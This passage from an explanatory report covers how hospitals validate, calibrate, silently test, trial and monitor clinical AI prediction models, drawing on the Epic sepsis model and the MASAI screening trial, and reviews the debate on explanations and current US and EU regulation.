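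4. Record how often clinicians accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, as well as correct decisions and time taken.
5. Compare the results with what would have happened if everyone had followed the model, as *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) did for sepsis treatment.

The test needs more clinicians than most published studies had. Suppose clinicians follow 70% of wrong advice when they see only the output. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, the hospital needs about 90 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each clinician sees six such cases, that is 15 clinicians per group, or about 23 if decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar (a correlation of 0.1). With the same correlation, detecting a fall to 60% would take about 90 clinicians per group.

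The test contains more model errors than normal work, so the hospital has to adjust the results to the model's real error rate. Suppose the model is right for 95% of patients, and the explanation raises acceptance of correct advice from 90% to 94% and of wrong advice from 50% to 64%. Among 1,000 patients, clinicians would reject correct advice 57 times instead of 95, but accept wrong advice 32 times instead of 25. They would make 31 fewer mistakes in total, and the hospital might reasonably adopt the display if the two kinds of mistake do similar harm. But it could not count the explanation as protection against a faulty model, because clinicians would follow more of the model's errors with it than without it.

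## The evidence needed before a model is used on patients

If a good explanation can lead clinicians to accept more of a model's errors, a hospital needs to know how many errors the model will make on its own patients. Tests on old records come first because they are cheaper than tests on live patients. Tests on live patients can then reveal faults that don't show up in old records.

### External validation

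External validation tests whether a model works outside the places where its developers built it. One well-known failure is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alarms in 18% of all stays. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

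Part of the gap came from how sepsis was labelled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which do not show when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so she learns little from an alarm based on her order.

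Later tests confirmed the low score but also showed that it varies widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies and found a score of 0.65, with chance explaining almost none of the variation between sites. Published results range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One good external validation would therefore have been weak evidence of how the model would perform at another hospital.

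In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

| Measurement | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
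| Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alarms per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis patients excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

At every site, the new version beat the old one, which scored 0.65 to 0.84. But if Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of cases. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. If those patients are included, Michigan's threshold catches about 42% of cases rather than 60%. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the old version.

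The example model would also do worse away from home. It scores 0.70 at hospital 1 and 0.59 at hospital 2.

### Calibration

Calibration measures whether a model's estimates match how often patients deteriorate. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* (2022) describes two versions of a model that scored 0.80 and 0.84 for ranking patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, but 1.4 and 1.5 times as many patients there had sepsis as the two versions predicted.

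Among 100 patients at hospital 2, the example model predicts 55 deteriorations, and about 25 occur. If the model's estimates were right, the number of deteriorations would fall between 47 and 63 about 95% of the time. The committee can therefore see after 100 patients that the estimates are wrong, without explaining any prediction or knowing that the model uses the type of scanner.

The comparison does not show what is wrong, though. The hospital's obvious repair would be to multiply every estimate by 0.25/0.55 to make the average correct, but this would do harm.

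| Patients at hospital 2 | Original estimate | Rescaled estimate | Observed risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary scan (40%) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Portable scan (60%) | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The rescaled model's average estimate is now right, but its estimates for both groups are wrong. With the alarm still set at 0.35, a patient with high lactate, fast breathing and an ordinary scan gets an estimate of 0.18 and no alarm. The original model raised an alarm for everyone who needed more care, while the rescaled one misses 40% of them.

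### Results for each group

Comparing predicted and observed risk within groups of patients can reveal errors that cancel out in the average, but choosing the groups is difficult. Wong and colleagues checked the new sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group. The same check at hospital 2 would not reveal the example model's errors if portable scans were equally common in all those groups.

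If an explanation has already made the committee suspicious of the scanner, it knows to split the results by type of scan.

A hospital needs time to collect enough patients from a small group to measure their risk precisely. With 100 patients in the group and an observed risk of 25%, the 95% interval is about 17% to 33%. If the group makes up 4% of admissions, the hospital needs 2,500 admissions to find those 100 patients.

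### A silent run

In a silent run, the software calculates estimates for current patients, but staff do not see the estimates. This tests the model on the data as they arrive. In old records every lactate result is present, but on the ward a result may come back an hour after the model needs it. If the software treats a missing result as normal, it underestimates the risk by 0.20 for every patient whose lactate is high but not yet reported. A test on the completed records will not show this error.

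A silent run can also give a warning before any outcomes are known. The example model would raise an alarm for 70 of every 100 patients at hospital 2, compared with 28 at hospital 1. The committee could see that on the first day and ask why. It would also learn whether the nurses could answer that many alarms.

The best time for a silent run is before anyone depends on a model. Wong and colleagues write that ideally they would have run both sepsis models silently side by side, but the four health systems already relied on such alarms for patient care. Instead, the old model ran silently after the new one had taken over. By then the new alarms could have influenced the labels, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alarm prompted those orders, it could look correct even when the patient did not have sepsis. The share of patients with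 sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, which makes a large effect on the labels unlikely.

### A trial of decisions or outcomes

A well-calibrated model can still fail to help patients, because staff may ignore it or already know what it predicts. Wong and colleagues' study was not designed to test whether the new sepsis model saves lives. An experiment on past cases, like those in the previous section, can test clinicians' decisions, but measuring the effect on patients requires a trial.

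The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest example of success. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

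*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The table shows the later results.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
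| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if its rate was less than 20% above the standard one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The AI method therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the count (82 compared with 93), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

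The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so most of the gain comes from finding more cancers. If some of the additional cancers would never have caused harm, finding them would raise sensitivity without benefiting the women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes this as unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial was not designed to measure deaths.

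The trial justified relying on the method without anyone having to explain why a mammogram got a score of 7. The marks on the images are a simple kind of local explanation, but the trial tested the scores, the marks and the reading rule together, so it cannot show what each contributed. The result also may not apply in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

The evidence from MASAI also covers only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 of a screening model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. That looks like an improvement, but under MASAI's rule it could also change how many mammograms get a second reader.

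Hospital 2 probably couldn't run a trial alone. It would need about 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the deterioration rate from 25% to 20%. It could run a trial with other hospitals, or rely on one done elsewhere if the patients, staffing and software version were similar.

### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

Patients, equipment and treatments change after a model goes into use, so the hospital has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes. It should decide before introducing the model what would make it switch the model off, because a committee that has spent a year introducing a tool will be tempted to explain away poor results.

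Suppose hospital 2 treats 100 patients a month and repairs the example model by setting the weight on S to zero. The model predicts 25 deteriorations a month, and the actual number typically differs from this by about four through chance. The committee could agree to investigate if the difference is more than 8, and to switch off the alarms if it is more than 12. With a sound model, the committee would investigate about once in two years and switch off the alarms about once in 30 years. If an update brought back the scanner fault, the model would predict 55 deteriorations, and the committee would switch off the alarms in the first month.

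Monthly limits often miss slow changes. If the average risk rose to 0.30, only about one month in 20 would reach the limit for stopping. Over a year, though, there would be about 60 more deteriorations than the 300 predicted, roughly four times what chance would explain. The committee should therefore check running totals as well. It should also repeat the local tests after every update.

A model that helps patients can also appear less accurate, because the care it prompts prevents some of the outcomes it predicts. At hospital 1, patients who trigger an alarm have an average risk of 0.45. If the extra care prevents a third of their deteriorations, the observed rate falls to 0.30 and the model seems to overestimate their risk. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data arose in a similar way. Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution. Comparing the results with the silent run and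 recording which patients received extra care both help.

A record of overruled outputs is also useful, because without it no one would know how often reviewers reverse the model's decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports on a pilot in which AI helps to decide whether Medicare, the US public insurer, will approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the share to 84%, so the reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals.

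### Are reasons needed as well?

Some philosophers and doctors think this kind of evidence is all a hospital needs, while others say that patients and clinicians are also owed reasons. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend toward one. They conclude that explanations are unnecessary as long as a clinician makes the final decision.

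London's lithium argument is the classic case for relying on tested performance. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods cannot reassure a doctor about a single decision, partly because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the output but not which features in those parts mattered. In their view, thorough validation is a better safeguard. Durán agrees about reliability but also wants experts to scrutinize the methods.

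Critics reply that models are more likely than drugs to perform worse in a new setting. One of the papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review mentions a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand, because the lighting was poor. Models do differ from lithium in this way, but the difference is a better reason to test them locally than to require explanations. A silent run would have revealed the ungradable images within days.

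The argument from catching errors has more force, at least for the people who build and buy models. Experiments give little support to the idea that explanations help clinicians reject bad advice at the bedside. But doctors found the asthma pattern by reading a model. London replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under standard care, and that with data on each patient's treatment it would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. Somebody still had to notice that the treatment data were missing. Similarly, a hospital that saw antibiotics among the inputs to Epic's first model could have raised the problem before collecting any outcomes.

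However, a simple form did not protect Epic's first model from errors. It was a kind of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the example model does. The second version, which combines many decision trees, is more accurate.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring explanations can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, because the best model may not be explainable. That is true of the best possible model for one population, but developers have limited data and hospitals have different patients. Removing the scanner from the example model raises its squared error at hospital 1 only from 0.175 to 0.185, but nearly halves its error at hospital 2.

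One argument for explanations is that a doctor who is responsible for a decision needs to know the reasons behind the advice she followed. Without them, the argument goes, she has no rational way to settle a disagreement with the model. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she should treat the model as one opinion among several, as she treats clinical guidelines, about half of whose recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison is weak, because guidelines usually state reasons that a doctor can dispute. She can learn from test results how often the model is right for similar patients, but not whether this patient is one of the exceptions. She could learn that from seeing the scanner's 0.50. In practice, clinicians may not see the responsibility as wholly theirs. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found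 that they largely left trust and accountability to institutions.

Patients have never had to understand how a treatment works to consent to it, only its risks and benefits. Many also accept diagnoses without a known cause. The strongest objection is that when a risk estimate turns directly into a recommendation, the patient loses the chance to weigh the outcome by what matters to her. A doctor who discusses the options with her would restore that chance, but an explanation of the model's arithmetic would not. Consent does require the risk figure to be right. A patient at hospital 2 who agrees to intensive care because she is told her risk is 0.80 has been misinformed if it is really 0.30.

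Fairness is the strongest argument for requiring reasons. A patient refused an intensive care bed is entitled to challenge the refusal, and an accuracy figure doesn't give her any reasons to dispute. Blackman and Veerapen accept that this rules out opaque models that decide alone, but say that a clinician who makes the decision can supply the reasons. That works only if the clinician has reasons of her own. If she simply followed the model, the patient needs to know the model's reasons, because there are no others.

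### What regulators ask for

US law treats reviewable reasons as grounds for less oversight. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding. According to the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the software must meet all four of these conditions:

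1. It does not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm and of what is known and unknown about the patient, according to the National Law Review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency thinks a professional may be unable to review the basis of advice for urgent decisions, but has not defined "urgent". Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours remains a device. The example model would probably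 be one too if it warned of deterioration within hours, even though it uses only the scanner type and never analyzes the X-ray.

The fourth condition assumes that a professional who can review the reasons will do so and will notice bad ones. The experiments with biased models suggest that she often won't, so a hospital should not take an exemption as evidence that a tool is safe.

For AI that does count as a device, the FDA recommended in draft guidance in January 2025 that manufacturers describe their data, report performance for subgroups and plan for monitoring. Under separate guidance finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can get certain updates authorized in advance if it specifies how it will test them.

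Since January 2025, US rules have required certified health record software that includes a predictive tool to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its training data, validation, known risks and maintenance. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. Nonalgorithmic reports that both requirements end on December 28, 2026, under *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from ONC, the federal office that oversees the certification.

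The office's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards", that compliance was a burden, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic replies that the information was really for the hospital teams who choose and check software. This is right, because those teams need it to decide what to test. A hospital can still demand the same 31 items in its contract and with every update, but a small hospital may lack the bargaining power.

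The European Union is slowly moving toward more disclosure. Article 13 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must include information that helps explain an output only where applicable, so Article 13 does not require a Shapley value for every patient.

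Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only uses on a particular list, which includes the triage of emergency patients. It does not cover a diagnostic model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so in practice it probably won't apply until December 2, 2027.

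### Reporting standards

Three standards help a committee read the studies a supplier sends. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what a study of a prediction model should report, including its data, its calibration and its performance across groups. Wong and colleagues followed it. PROBAST+AI, the checklist by Moons and colleagues, helps readers judge whether such a study is likely to be biased and whether it applies to their patients. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in live care, in which researchers should report errors, how people used the system and any changes made to it during the study.

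A complete report can still describe a bad model. The standards are most useful for finding gaps, such as a missing calibration result in a study that reports a ranking score.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model works outside the developers' hospital | External validation at several sites | This hospital may differ from all of them |
| Its estimates are the right size here | Calibration on local outcomes | Errors in different groups can cancel out |
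| It works for each group of patients | Predicted and observed risk by group | Small groups, and groups nobody thought to check |
| It works on live data | Silent run | How staff will respond to it |
| Patients are better off | Randomized trial | Other settings and later versions |
| It still works | Monitoring with a rule for stopping | Treatment can hide whether predictions were right |
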